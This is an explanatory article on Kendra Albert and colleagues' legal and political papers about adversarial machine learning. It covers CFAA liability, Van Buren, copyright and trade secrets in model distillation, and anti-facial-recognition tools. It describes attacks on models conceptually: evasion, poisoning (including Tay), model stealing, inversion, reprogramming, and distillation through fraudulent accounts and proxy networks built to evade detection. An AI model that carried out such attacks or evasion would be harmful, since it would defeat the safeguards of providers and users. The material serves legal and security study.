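# Kendra Albert, Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, and the law and politics of adversarial machine learning

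## Attacks on machine learning and the first legal paper, 2018

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deceive machine learning systems, corrupt them or make them leak information, and how to prevent such attacks. These systems learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so they are vulnerable to attacks that ordinary software does not face. Computer scientists had been demonstrating these attacks since 2004, but by 2018 US judges had rarely encountered them, and few lawyers had asked which ones were illegal.

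Kendra Albert spent seven years at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, practicing technology law and teaching students to practice it, and then co-founded the law firm Albert Sellars, according to a profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research center on the internet and society. The clinic gives clients free legal help on matters involving technology and social justice, and its students work on those matters. Albert wrote the papers on adversarial machine learning with people from outside the clinic, as scholarship rather than casework. The subject was something of a sideline for Albert, who names a 2018 statute on online platforms, sex trafficking and prostitution as the focus of their legal scholarship.

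Albert's regular co-author was Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft. The two wrote the first paper, *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), with David O'Brien and Salomé Viljoen of the Berkman Klein Center. Legal scholar Jonathon Penney and security technologist Bruce Schneier joined them on later papers.

### Five attacks and one statute

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the system gives a wrong answer. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make a self-driving car's software mistake it for another sign. The legal papers also call this a perturbation attack and call the altered input an adversarial example. A poisoning attack happens earlier, while the system is still learning. For example, a spammer who gets thousands of junk messages labeled as legitimate mail trains the filter to let junk through.

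Other attacks extract information from a trained model. Model stealing, or model extraction, means building a working copy of a model from its responses to many queries. For example, a rival might send a credit-scoring service thousands of invented applicants and train its own model on the scores it gets back. Model inversion means inferring private features of the training data from a model's outputs, such as a rough likeness of a person whose photographs were used to train a face recognition system. Membership inference, which the 2018 paper does not cover, means finding out whether a given record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learned that a neighbor's record was in the training data would also learn that the neighbor has HIV.

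The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress first enacted in 1984, is the main US federal law against hacking. It forbids accessing a computer without authorization, exceeding authorized access, and damaging a computer without authorization. Both prosecutors and victims can bring cases under it.

### Poisoned doses and altered checks

Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote for machine learning researchers with no legal training. They explained how US law might apply to specific attacks that other researchers had proposed or demonstrated.

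Their easiest case is an attacker who intercepts and alters a ready-made model while someone downloads it over an unencrypted connection. They see a straightforward violation of the CFAA because the attacker has tampered with a file without authorization, and it makes little difference that the file is a machine learning model.

Poisoning is a harder case. The paper's example is an experiment by Matthew Jagielski and colleagues, who corrupted a healthcare dataset and changed the doses of a tenth of the patients by 359%. The attacker need not break into anything. The authors thought the prosecution's strongest argument would be that the poisoned examples were "code" that the attacker transmitted and that damaged the model. They were less sure about systems that learn from whoever talks to them, such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up abusive language from Twitter users in 2016. It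 is hard to say which message turned the input from innocuous to malicious, or at what point Tay counted as damaged, and the authors left both questions open.

They then applied the same argument to a bank check. An attacker alters the image of a check so that the bank's recognition system reads a higher amount. They argued that the altered image becomes code once the computer processes it, and that the damage is the money the bank loses. The claim about damage is probably the weakest step in the paper. In the CFAA, damage means an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A bank whose software misreads one check has lost money, but the software still works as it did before. A prosecutor could reply that the bank's record of the amount is now false, which looks more like an impairment of data, but they did not make that argument in the paper.

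The paper also made a fallback argument. Banks' terms of service prohibit malicious activity, and some courts had held that breaking such terms counts as exceeding authorized access. The paper called this argument controversial, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision has since removed most of its force. The paper also predicted that prosecutors would add a charge of wire fraud, which seems a better fit for someone who tricks a bank into overpaying.

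### The crashed drone and the requests to researchers

The drone scenario concerns tort law, the civil law of injuries, rather than criminal law. An adversarial example causes a consumer camera drone's image recognition to fail, and the drone crashes and hurts someone. The attacker may be impossible to find, so the injured person seeks compensation from the manufacturer.

To show negligence, that person must compare what the manufacturer did with what a careful manufacturer would have done. In 2018 nobody could say what a careful manufacturer would do, because the industry had no standard for protecting a system against adversarial examples. The authors also cited an argument by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that adversarial examples will exist for any model that makes any errors at all on test data. If so, a company that bought the best image recognition on the market would still be selling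 a vulnerable drone. Courts had generally not held software vendors liable for conventional attacks on their products, although the authors thought physical harm from machine learning products might change that.

It may also be unclear whose component failed. In the paper's scenario, the manufacturer takes a model that academics posted in a public library, converts it to a different software framework and runs it on a commercial cloud service. Siva Kumar and colleagues did not guess who would pay, and expected the answer to wait for a trial.

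Two of the paper's three requests to researchers address problems of this kind. The authors wanted people who publish a defense to test it with shared tools and report where it falls short, so that courts and engineers would have a basis for judging reasonable care. They also wanted a realistic ranking of threats, since an attacker can often get past a system with cruder methods than an adversarial example. They suggested ranking threats with DREAD, a scoring scheme from software security that rates an attack by the damage it does, how reliably it works, how easy it is to launch, how many users it affects and how easily an attacker could discover it.

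The second request was to build systems with forensics in mind, including alarms, logs and a plan for responding to attacks. Without these, an investigator may never learn who was responsible, in which case it hardly matters which statute applies.

The last request was that researchers consider civil liberties. An oppressive government might seek backdoors in consumer systems, and a dissident might wear specially printed glasses to defeat face recognition, so an attack can be worth protecting. The 2018 paper covers this in one paragraph, and the authors' next paper discusses it at length.

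### Copied models and recovered data

In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that they could reconstruct the models behind commercial prediction services just by querying them. BigML, one of the affected companies, replied on its blog that stealing software "violates intellectual property law", and that this remained a disincentive however easy the theft. Siva Kumar and colleagues objected that BigML had assumed the violation without proof, and they thought it was probably wrong about copyright.

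They reason that copyright protects code as a "literary work", meaning the particular way someone wrote it, and leaves others free to imitate what the code does. A person who rebuilds a model from its answers never sees the original code. If the original and the copy are both decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of branching questions, they may give the same answers to every query and still differ in their exact implementation. In that case, the copy does not infringe.

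Recovering training data calls for a different analysis because the attacker does reproduce something that went into the model. The paper's example is work by Matt Fredrikson and colleagues, who used a method called hill climbing. The attacker guesses at a training record, makes small changes, keeps those that raise the model's confidence in its answer, and repeats until the guess resembles the real record.

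Whether the data's owner can sue for copyright infringement depends on the kind of data. Copyright does not protect facts, even ones that were expensive to gather, so anyone may copy patients' ages and doses from a table. It may protect the way someone selected and arranged facts, but a reconstruction made of approximations is unlikely to share that arrangement. Images and audio are copyrightable, so an owner whose pictures can be reconstructed from a model has a better chance. The authors thought the law was unclear for information derived from pictures, such as pixel values or general image characteristics.

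That better chance is limited in practice because the company running the model often has no copyright in the pictures. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) points out that AI developers generally scrape their training data from other people. If a model leaks a photograph, the photographer might have a claim, but the developer usually would not.

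That left two other protections. A model might qualify as a trade secret, but its owner would have to show reasonable precautions against disclosure. The company could also forbid copying in its terms of service, which form a contract with users of the query interface. The authors warned that such a contract creates rights only against those users. If one of them publishes a reconstructed model, the company may not be able to enforce the terms against anyone else who obtains it.

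### Distillation as a test of the prediction

By 2026 the United States and China were in a dispute over the copying of AI models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. AI companies routinely distill their own models into cheaper versions, but the dispute is over rivals who do it without permission. A Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a typical small project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

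Distillation is in one respect a looser kind of copying than the kind discussed in the 2018 paper, since the student model picks up only selected skills from the teacher. If a close functional copy does not infringe, a partial one should be safer still. But a distiller also stores the teacher's answers word for word, and the argument about function does not settle whether copying that text infringes, because text is expression.

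Henderson and Lemley argue that the model's developer probably owns no copyright in the answers, because the US Copyright Office refuses to register works that a machine produces without creative input from a human author. If anyone owns the copyright, it is the user who wrote the prompt, and developers' terms typically assign the output to the user anyway.

They go further than the 2018 paper and doubt that copyright protects a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. If they are right, even copying the weights outright may not infringe. Copying a program's machine-readable code does infringe, although that code is also a string of numbers. They distinguish it from weights because a compiler translates it from something a programmer wrote, whereas an automated training process sets the weights.

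Later commentary agrees about distillation. Philipp's *From Prompt to Clone* (2026) finds that it is unlikely to be infringement under existing law, and Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) says copyright "can be ruled out". The law firm Fenwick's analysis, *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, reports that the Copyright Office has rejected arguments that the law must change to counter foreign competition of this kind.

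Developers' complaints also support the 2018 prediction. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said this violated its terms of service and regional access restrictions, and did not mention copyright. The prediction has held up well, but the support comes from scholars and companies' choice of words, and a judge could still disagree.

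The trade secret analysis has held up less well. Siva Kumar and colleagues mentioned only the need for precautions, but the bigger obstacle now looks like federal trade secret law's treatment of reverse engineering a publicly available product as a proper way to learn how it works. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* compares this to distillation, in which a competitor pays for access to a model, studies how it behaves and builds its own. It also gives the counterargument that distillation reaches past the finished product to the learned representations inside it, which cost billions of dollars in computing.

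Sokhansanj thinks such a claim is very unlikely to succeed, because anyone with an account can get ordinary outputs. The nearest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a claim over mass scraping of insurance quotes proceed, but that case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. OpenEvidence used the theory when it sued a competitor in February 2025, as Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) reported.

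At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned that collecting model outputs could sometimes be intellectual-property theft. Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting in cases where it was theft, AsiaOne reports. If the lawyers are right, there are very few such cases.

That leaves contract, where the 2018 warning has proved accurate. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models to train competitors. But Henderson and Lemley observe that a user can post a model's answers online, and a rival who collects them there has not agreed to the terms. They doubt that the terms are fully enforceable even against users who accepted them, because some courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law allows people to copy. Terms can still frighten people. Midjourney, an image generation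 company, once threatened to "come find" users whose infringement cost it money, while researchers were testing whether such models reproduce copyrighted work. It dropped the wording after the researchers complained.

The 2018 paper treated model stealing as a matter for intellectual property law and did not discuss whether the CFAA applied to it. That division now looks too strict, since Sokhansanj regards the CFAA as a more promising route against mass distillation than trade secret law, because distillers return under false identities after providers cut off suspected accounts. Anthropic described one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make it harder to detect.

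## The political argument and its follow-up studies, 2020–2021

The 2018 paper contained a one-paragraph request that researchers consider civil liberties. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) developed this point into a full argument in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*. They claimed that making a machine learning system harder to attack can harm the people it is used to watch or judge, using facial recognition as their main example.

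### Bridges, legibility and masks

The argument begins with Langdon Winner, a political theorist who wrote in 1980 that the design of a technology can make some social arrangements possible and rule out others. His best-known example is the low bridges over the parkways between New York City and Long Island. He pointed to evidence that the builders kept them low so that buses could not pass, which shut out the mostly poor New Yorkers of color who relied on public transit.

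The bridge story is doubtful. Albert and colleagues cite Winner's essay alongside a 1999 article by Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, but don't mention that the article disputes the story and includes the bridges among "urban legends" in its title. The story isn't settled history, but Albert and colleagues' argument holds without it because the argument depends on what facial recognition does.

Albert and colleagues rely more on the second idea they borrow, the anthropologist James C. Scott's "legibility." Scott used the word for what states achieved when they replaced complicated local customs, such as who held which land or how families chose names, with standard records that officials could read from far away. Albert and colleagues see machine learning as a new way of doing this. Software can match faces to names for everyone in a square, a task that used to require people who knew the faces.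 This combination of scale and legibility attracts governments and other institutions that want to control large populations.

The people in the square usually have no say in the matter. While the paper was being written, news broke about Clearview AI, a company that collects faces from the public internet so its customers can identify strangers. Anyone who wanted to opt out had to send Clearview a picture of their government ID.

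Security researchers call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker, and "Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning" argues that this word hides a political choice. In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced a program to make machine learning "safe and incapable of being deceived". Albert and their co-authors asked who was supposed to be safe, and from whom. A facial recognition system cannot tell whether a person in a mask is a protester or a bank robber, so a defense that identifies the robber also identifies the protester. This is the paper's main argument, and it seems right. How much it should weigh against the benefits of a defense depends on who wears masks in a given place, and the paper gives no general way to settle that.

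### Three attacks with good uses

Albert and colleagues give three examples of attacks that someone might want to keep possible. The first is membership inference. A person could use it to find out whether a company trained a facial recognition system on their photograph, and so whether they have grounds to sue. But the same attack could expose the hospital patients with HIV in the earlier example. A defense that stops a nosy neighbor also stops the person looking for their own photograph. Albert and colleagues do not discuss the risk to patients of leaving the attack possible.

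The second is evasion. Photographers who document a protest could alter their pictures before posting them, so that software cannot pick out the faces. This is the most convincing of the three, because it benefits the people in the picture and exposes nobody else's data.

The third concerns credit. If a lender keeps its model secret, an outsider may have few ways to learn whether it relies on race or gender other than to recover the model through queries. The authors put this under model inversion, but it is closer to model stealing. The label matters because the defenses can differ. A lender could blur its answers enough to protect past applicants' data and still leave an auditor able to work, whereas a strict cap on queries, which is an obvious defense against model stealing, would stop the auditor too. (The auditor would also run a legal risk, which Albert and others took up in a separate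 paper.)

### The arms race

The paper then describes a contest between a surveillance state and dissidents. The state uses facial recognition to suppress a peaceful protest, and the protesters put on masks. When the state adopts software that can recognize partly covered faces, they switch to clothing designed to disrupt it. The state then hardens the system with a toolkit from the Chinese company Baidu, and the protesters try 3D-printed glasses. Finally, the state abandons facial recognition and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

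Albert and colleagues admit that this story may sound far-fetched, but they take it to show that ordinary security thinking can lead to more invasive surveillance. In the story, however, the state moves to iris and gait recognition because the glasses might work. It would have had less reason to look beyond faces if its defenses had held. The story is therefore at least as much a warning about successful attacks as about defenses, and protesters who rely on evasion may prompt the state to adopt more invasive methods.

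The paper also has little discussion of systems that nobody has a good reason to attack. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, gives several examples: a small alteration to an X-ray could lead to a wrong diagnosis, and other attacks could get fraudulent payments past a bank's checks or defective products past an inspection.

Robustness also helps where there is no attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. Someone who deliberately searches for failures can find the worst case much sooner, and engineers can then fix it before it causes an accident.

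None of this refutes Albert and colleagues, who asked security workers to consider the consequences of defenses, not to stop building them. But it does make their request hard for laboratory researchers to follow. A general method for making image recognition robust will work in both a tumor detector and a police camera. The researcher who publishes it cannot choose which of these it is used for, while a company that sells a finished system can at least choose its customers.

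### Remedies from the spyware debate

Most of the paper's remedies are therefore for vendors, and come from the debate over commercial spyware, which companies sell to governments for secretly monitoring people's devices. Researchers had documented authoritarian governments using spyware against activists and dissidents, and campaigners had responded by proposing standards for the industry.

Albert and colleagues want vendors of machine learning systems to commit to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out what companies should do to avoid and remedy abuses. Vendors would check how customers use their products, turn away governments with poor human rights records, and refuse to harden a system for a client who might use it against protesters, for example. Refusing to harden such systems is the most useful of these measures because it targets the exact harm the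 paper describes. Albert and colleagues also ask the people who secure these systems to find out where their work will end up.

The paper also proposes mandatory features that log and report how customers use a system and what attacks it meets, and that disable the system automatically when they detect misuse. This proposal fits badly with the rest. At a protest, a log of attacks on a facial recognition system would record people who tried to hide their faces. The paper does not say who would receive the reports, and an authoritarian government could demand them. Whoever defines misuse could also use automatic disabling to switch off a tool that a human rights group depends on.

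They concede that none of these ideas is perfect and that voluntary practices had struggled to overcome systematic abuse in the spyware industry. This is a large concession, since nearly everything they recommend is voluntary. Their introduction mentions a stronger remedy, the bans that several US municipalities had placed on police use of facial recognition.

### Hats and shirts tested on one person

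Protesters can rely on these attacks only if the attacks work for them. Advocates had already approached several members of the group about using them in dangerous situations. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, December 2020) examined how researchers had tested such attacks on people.

They chose seven papers on patches, headwear, shirts and glasses meant to defeat person detection or facial recognition, with particular attention to work that had attracted press coverage. One paper did not give the number of test subjects. The other six used 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 and 10 people, for a total of 25. Four of the seven reported nothing about who the subjects were, and only one reported race. The subjects were often the researchers themselves, their friends or their colleagues. *The New Yorker* ran a long story featuring an "invisibility cloak" that its makers had physically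 tested on one person.

None of the seven papers discussed consent procedures or formal ethical approval. Some researchers may still have obtained consent, and the reviewers allow that those who tested on themselves may not have thought of themselves as subjects. Only one paper, which involved shining infrared light at people's faces, discussed possible harm to participants. Its authors said they recruited so few people because of the medical risk.

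The seven papers were chosen partly for their publicity, so they cannot represent the whole field, but they are a fair sample of what an activist would have read about in the news. For that reader, the small numbers of test subjects are alarming. A trial with one subject cannot show whether skin color, build or the way a shirt hangs changes how an attack works. The reviewers asked researchers to recruit the people whom surveillance affects most, to test from different angles and in different places, and to describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. They also wanted journals to make authors state the limits of their trials prominently.

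A recent trial comes much closer to what they asked for. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, painted the faces of 20 volunteers of varied ethnic backgrounds and took 1,120 photographs, in five poses and at two distances. They had ethical approval and the volunteers' consent. When the faces were unpainted, ten recognition models matched photographs of the same person 99.5% of the time on average. The best design lowered this to 80%, compared with 95% for a random design.

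Five of the ten models still scored above 90% against the best design. The same design had done much better in simulation, cutting average accuracy to 26% on computer-generated pictures of painted faces. A protester who had read only the simulated result would have trusted the paint far too much, which is the danger Albert and colleagues had described. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that their paint might work better against a search through a huge database, where faces are harder to tell apart, but they did not test this. They also say that covering the face would usually be simpler and more effective.

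The Luxembourg Army funded the trial, and the researchers mention military uses as well as protests. The 2020 review had warned that better attacks would "work both ways", since others could turn them against the groups they were meant to protect.

### What researchers said their work was for

The next study, *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021), examined what specialists wrote about their own work to find out why so few of them were building tools for resistance. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, had begun to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, including its possible harms.

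They started with all 1,918 accepted papers, filtered the titles for words such as "robust" and "attack", and read the 154 that remained to find those about attacks on machine learning or defenses against them. This left 91 papers, of which 88 had an impact statement. All four authors labeled the 16 papers the conference had chosen as spotlights, and two labeled each of the others. They settled disagreements by discussion.

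In 62 of the 88 statements, the researchers treated robustness as good in itself, whatever the system was for. Eleven did not, and the other 15 were unclear. In 38 statements, they cast attackers as bad and defenders as good; eight rejected that view and 42 took no position. Only five discussed the ethics of doing the research, and 58 mostly repeated their papers' conclusions or plans for future work. Of the 91 papers, 32 had military funding, though the study does not show that the funding shaped anyone's views.

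The first result supports Albert and colleagues' thesis well. The second is weaker than they make it sound. They write that most of these researchers hold both assumptions, but 38 out of 88 is a minority, and a majority only of the 46 statements that expressed a view either way. They also drew up their categories after reading some of the same papers, and they were testing a view they already held. Researchers who must write an impact statement to get a paper into a conference may write whatever seems least likely to draw objections from reviewers. Albert and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by making their conclusion conditional on the statements being accurate.

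They left membership inference out of the study because they classed it as an attack on the privacy of training data. That description is fair, and the politics paper does not discuss this privacy aspect of the attack.

The neglect they complained about has since eased. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023), a survey with the same aim, still found that most work in the field did not prioritize beneficial uses. But by August 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) could survey, in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, five research communities that had separately used attacks to protect images, for purposes such as hiding faces and stopping AI from imitating an artist. Many protective attacks now exist, but it is much less clear that they protect people.

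### Whether the protection works

The most serious objection concerns tools that alter photographs before people post them. The best known, Fawkes, had more than 500,000 downloads. Its users hoped that a facial recognition model trained on their altered photographs would learn the wrong features and so fail to recognize them later in an ordinary picture. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that this kind of poisoning attack cannot work for long, because users cannot change the alteration after posting a photograph, and a company can keep the photograph for years and try every new model on it.

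Their experiments support this. An ordinary model misidentified users protected by Fawkes or a similar tool called LowKey 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. After the researchers adapted the model to the tools, protected users were no harder to recognize than anyone else. A company could also have defeated the tools by waiting for newer models, which overcame each one within a year of its release. One unaltered photograph online was enough to undo most of the benefit.

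They could also pick out altered photographs with 99.8% precision, and missed almost none. So the tool might draw police attention to its users, and it might persuade cautious people to post pictures they would otherwise keep private. The researchers concluded that only legislation could help.

The objection does not apply in the same way to someone who wears a disguise in front of a camera. The operator has to commit to a defense first and the wearer can adapt to it, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think the wearer has the advantage. In principle, the politics paper's example of masked protesters therefore survives the objection. But the face paint trial suggests that the advantage is modest against good models, and a protester seldom knows which model the operator is using.

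Newer photo filters still have this problem. In tests on a standard set of face photographs, the best filters in *AuraMask* (2026) matched LowKey and beat Fawkes. But an opponent with a reference picture altered by the same filter could cancel the protection. The tests also used existing models, so they don't show how well the filters will work against future ones.

Artists want to stop machines from learning from their work, rather than to stay hidden. *Nightshade* (2023) presents a tool that makes pictures harmful to train on, and treats detection as an advantage because a developer who spots the altered pictures and throws them out is no longer training on them. This argument assumes that the developer will discard suspicious pictures instead of cleaning them.

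The protections added by several other tools have become easy to remove. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, found that ordinary image generators could undo six protection schemes, covering faces, artworks and watermarks, across eight case studies. The generators outperformed purpose-built removal methods and required little skill to use, so these protections are unlikely to deter even amateurs.

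Even when an imitator doesn't clean the pictures first, protection varies from one picture to the next. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) applied six protection methods to 300 artworks and trained a model to imitate each one. They counted an artwork as protected if about half the imitations lost its style or came out too distorted to use, an undemanding standard. On one measure of style, when every artwork got the same treatment, 18% of them failed to meet this standard, as did 48% of the hardest quarter. Choosing the treatment for each artwork cut these figures to about 4% and 3%. But when the imitator first cleaned the pictures thoroughly, no treatment protected many of them, and the method can then only warn the artist before posting.

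In their survey, Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness across the field. Researchers have mostly tested their protections against opponents who do not adapt, and have little evidence from outside the laboratory. Among tools meant to stop AI from editing pictures or impersonating the people in them, only three had been tested against a commercial or other outside service, and none had a record of sustained use. Zhang and colleagues urge researchers to stop promising absolute prevention and to measure how much effort it takes to remove a protection. Removing the ones that Pleimling's group tested now takes roughly as much effort as running an image generator.

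## Computer fraud law before and after Van Buren, 2020–2022

An outsider who checks a lender's secret model for racial bias by rebuilding it from queries probably breaks the lender's terms of service. In 2020, whether the outsider also broke federal hacking law could depend on where in the United States the case was heard. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney, Schneier and Albert (2020) assessed the legal risk of eight kinds of attack. They also predicted how the Supreme Court would rule on the same point of law in an upcoming case about a corrupt police sergeant.

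### Access and damage

They concentrated on two provisions of the CFAA. The first, Section 1030(a)(2)(C), forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and so obtaining information from a "protected computer", which in practice means any computer connected to the internet. People with no permission to use a system act "without authorization", while "exceeds authorized access" applies to insiders, who have permission but go beyond it. A customer who queries a machine learning service is an insider in this sense.

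Section 1030(a)(5)(A) covers anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. It applies to both insiders and outsiders. Typical cases involve viruses, or floods of traffic or email that stop a system from working.

Federal appeals courts had split four to three over when insiders exceed their authorized access. The First, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, which include Massachusetts, Texas and Illinois, took the broad view that users did so if they obtained information for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaking a contract, a workplace policy or terms of service. Under this view, a departing employee who downloaded company files in breach of a confidentiality agreement could be liable. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits, which include New York and California, took the narrow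 view that the user also had to get around a technical barrier. The remaining circuits had not settled the question.

### A customer who can only send queries

To compare attacks, Siva Kumar and colleagues imagined a paid service, such as image recognition. The attacker is a legitimate customer who sends queries and sees the answers, but knows nothing about the training data or the algorithm. The service's terms, based on Google's, forbid customers to reverse engineer the source code, disrupt the service, build databases from its content, make derivative works or misrepresent where the content came from.

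The table gives their answers on whether each attack would violate the CFAA.

| Attack | Access provision, narrow reading | Access provision, broad reading | Damage provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No |
| Model inversion | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference | No | Possible | No |
| Model stealing | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
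| Supply chain attack | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting software flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reprogramming means sending queries that make a model do a different job. Researchers had made an image classifier count squares, and a spammer might make a photo service solve image CAPTCHAs. In a supply chain attack, someone tampers with a model or its code before the victim installs it. The last row covers ordinary hacking of the software a model runs on.

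The columns differ on model stealing, for example. Researchers had copied models hosted by Microsoft, Google, IBM and others just by querying them, with over 80% accuracy for less than $3. On the narrow reading, this is not an offense because the customer bypasses no technical barrier.

On the broad reading, the answer depends on the terms. The authors doubted that a court would punish customers for what they inferred from answers they were entitled to receive. But a court might decide that they had reverse engineered the source code or made a derivative work, both of which the terms forbid. The 2018 paper contains a good reply to the reverse engineering charge, since a person who rebuilds a model from its answers never sees its code. The damage provision does not apply because the original model still works as well as before.

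A customer who poisons a model, like the spammer who gets junk mail labeled as legitimate, doesn't bypass a barrier either. But the poisoned spam filter works worse for everyone, which the authors thought was very likely an impairment of its integrity. They again used the example of Tay, which Microsoft had withdrawn within 24 hours, but did not return to the 2018 paper's question of which message did the damage. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the sender intended to cause damage.

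The entry for reprogramming is the hardest to defend. The authors say that this attack also impairs the system's integrity, but making a classifier count squares does not change the classifier, which can still label the next customer's pictures correctly. If reprogramming counts as damage, it is hard to see why an evasion attack does not.

### Whether a trick counts as damage

By 2020, Siva Kumar and Albert had dropped the 2018 paper's argument that fooling a bank's check-reading software counts as damage. They instead took damage to mean something closer to corrupted or deleted files, or data that has become less complete or usable. One wrong answer from a system involves none of these. They didn't explain the change, but the later view fits the statute better.

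Their "no" for evasion on the broad reading is less secure because it depends on their choice of terms, which don't forbid misleading the model. The 2018 paper had pointed out that banks' terms prohibit malicious activity, and under such terms the entry should have been "possible".

Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) had found the question much closer. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, they applied the CFAA to a series of hypothetical cases and concluded that the answer was unclear. Three members of this University of Washington team had shown that an altered stop sign could fool a classifier. In a passage reproduced by Boing Boing (2018), the team compares a person who defaces a stop sign to mislead a driverless car with a shoplifter who uses makeup to mislead a store's face recognition system. The first trick can injure people, and nobody has a right to alter a stop sign, whereas anyone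 may wear makeup. Under the CFAA, however, the two cases look much the same, because both people deliberately give a machine false information.

Calo and colleagues worried that courts would struggle to punish people who endanger others without also punishing people who wear makeup to avoid surveillance. This problem doesn't arise under the 2020 table's reading of the CFAA, which covers neither group. The masked protester described in the politics paper would not be liable under the CFAA, but prosecutors would need another law to charge the person who defaced the stop sign.

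### The argument for a narrow law

Siva Kumar and colleagues hoped the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, which they argued would improve security. Companies that could not rely on their terms of service would have to build better technical defenses, and researchers would be freer to test them. Terms of service also deter the wrong people, they argued, because researchers read them and worry while criminals ignore them. The authors compared such terms to security theater, measures that look protective but achieve little. They added that companies could still sue under state law, for example for breach of contract.

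The best reply is that companies lose both a deterrent and a remedy. A rival firm with assets and a reputation may ignore a contract but fear a federal prosecution. Contract claims are also weaker than the authors suggest, because a company may struggle to prove a loss. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, report that when researchers break a website's terms without seriously damaging it, the damages a company can recover are typically at or near zero. That is good news for researchers, but it means that the remedy the authors pointed to is sometimes worth very little. (Sellars is Albert's law partner.)

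The first reason also has a problem. If a company responds to a narrow reading of the law by capping queries or blocking suspicious accounts, a researcher who gets around those technical barriers still risks liability under that reading, so the credit auditor could end up no better off.

Some evidence supports the argument about researchers. For *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues had four security experts ask 75 makers of consumer technology for permission to test a product. Only 30 companies responded, and most companies either would not discuss permission or attached significant restrictions. Academics got a better response than independent researchers. In a separate survey of more than 100 people who look for security flaws, almost a quarter had faced legal threats or action over their work.

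Two of the experts the team first approached withdrew because they feared retribution from companies, some of which funded their projects. Changing the CFAA would not remove this chilling effect. The study covered conventional products rather than machine learning, and legal risks from copyright and contract law as well as the CFAA. It shows that researchers had reason to worry, but cannot establish how much a narrower CFAA would relieve that worry.

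### The sergeant's search

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo recorded the request and reported it, and the FBI set up a test in which Albo offered Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a license plate in a police database, supposedly to find out whether a woman was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search with his own valid login, although his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the access provision, a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction.

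On June 3, 2021, the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three, according to its *No. 19-783* docket. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) depends on the meaning of the word "so". Under the CFAA, people exceed authorized access if they use their access to obtain information they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to cover any circumstance, including the reason for the search. Barrett took it to refer back to the method the sentence had just mentioned, which is using a computer that the person may access. On her reading, an employee who may open Folder Y does not violate this provision by opening it for a bad reason, but does violate it by opening Folder X if that folder is off limits.

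Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, in which a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and the same is true of each part of it. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, thought whether someone is entitled to information depends on the circumstances. Barrett replied that such a rule would turn millions of ordinary people into criminals, including anyone who reads the news on a work computer against company policy.

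Siva Kumar and colleagues had correctly predicted the result, relying on the law's original focus on hacking and on the same fear of making ordinary users criminals. Barrett, however, based the decision mainly on the grammar of the definition and treated the consequences as extra support.

After the ruling, the table's broad column no longer applies. The two access columns had differed on model inversion, membership inference, model stealing, reprogramming and poisoning, and for all five the answer is now the narrow column's "no". For the first three, the broad reading was the only CFAA risk in the table. Reprogramming or poisoning a model still carries risk under the damage provision, because Van Buren was not charged under it and the ruling did not change that column.

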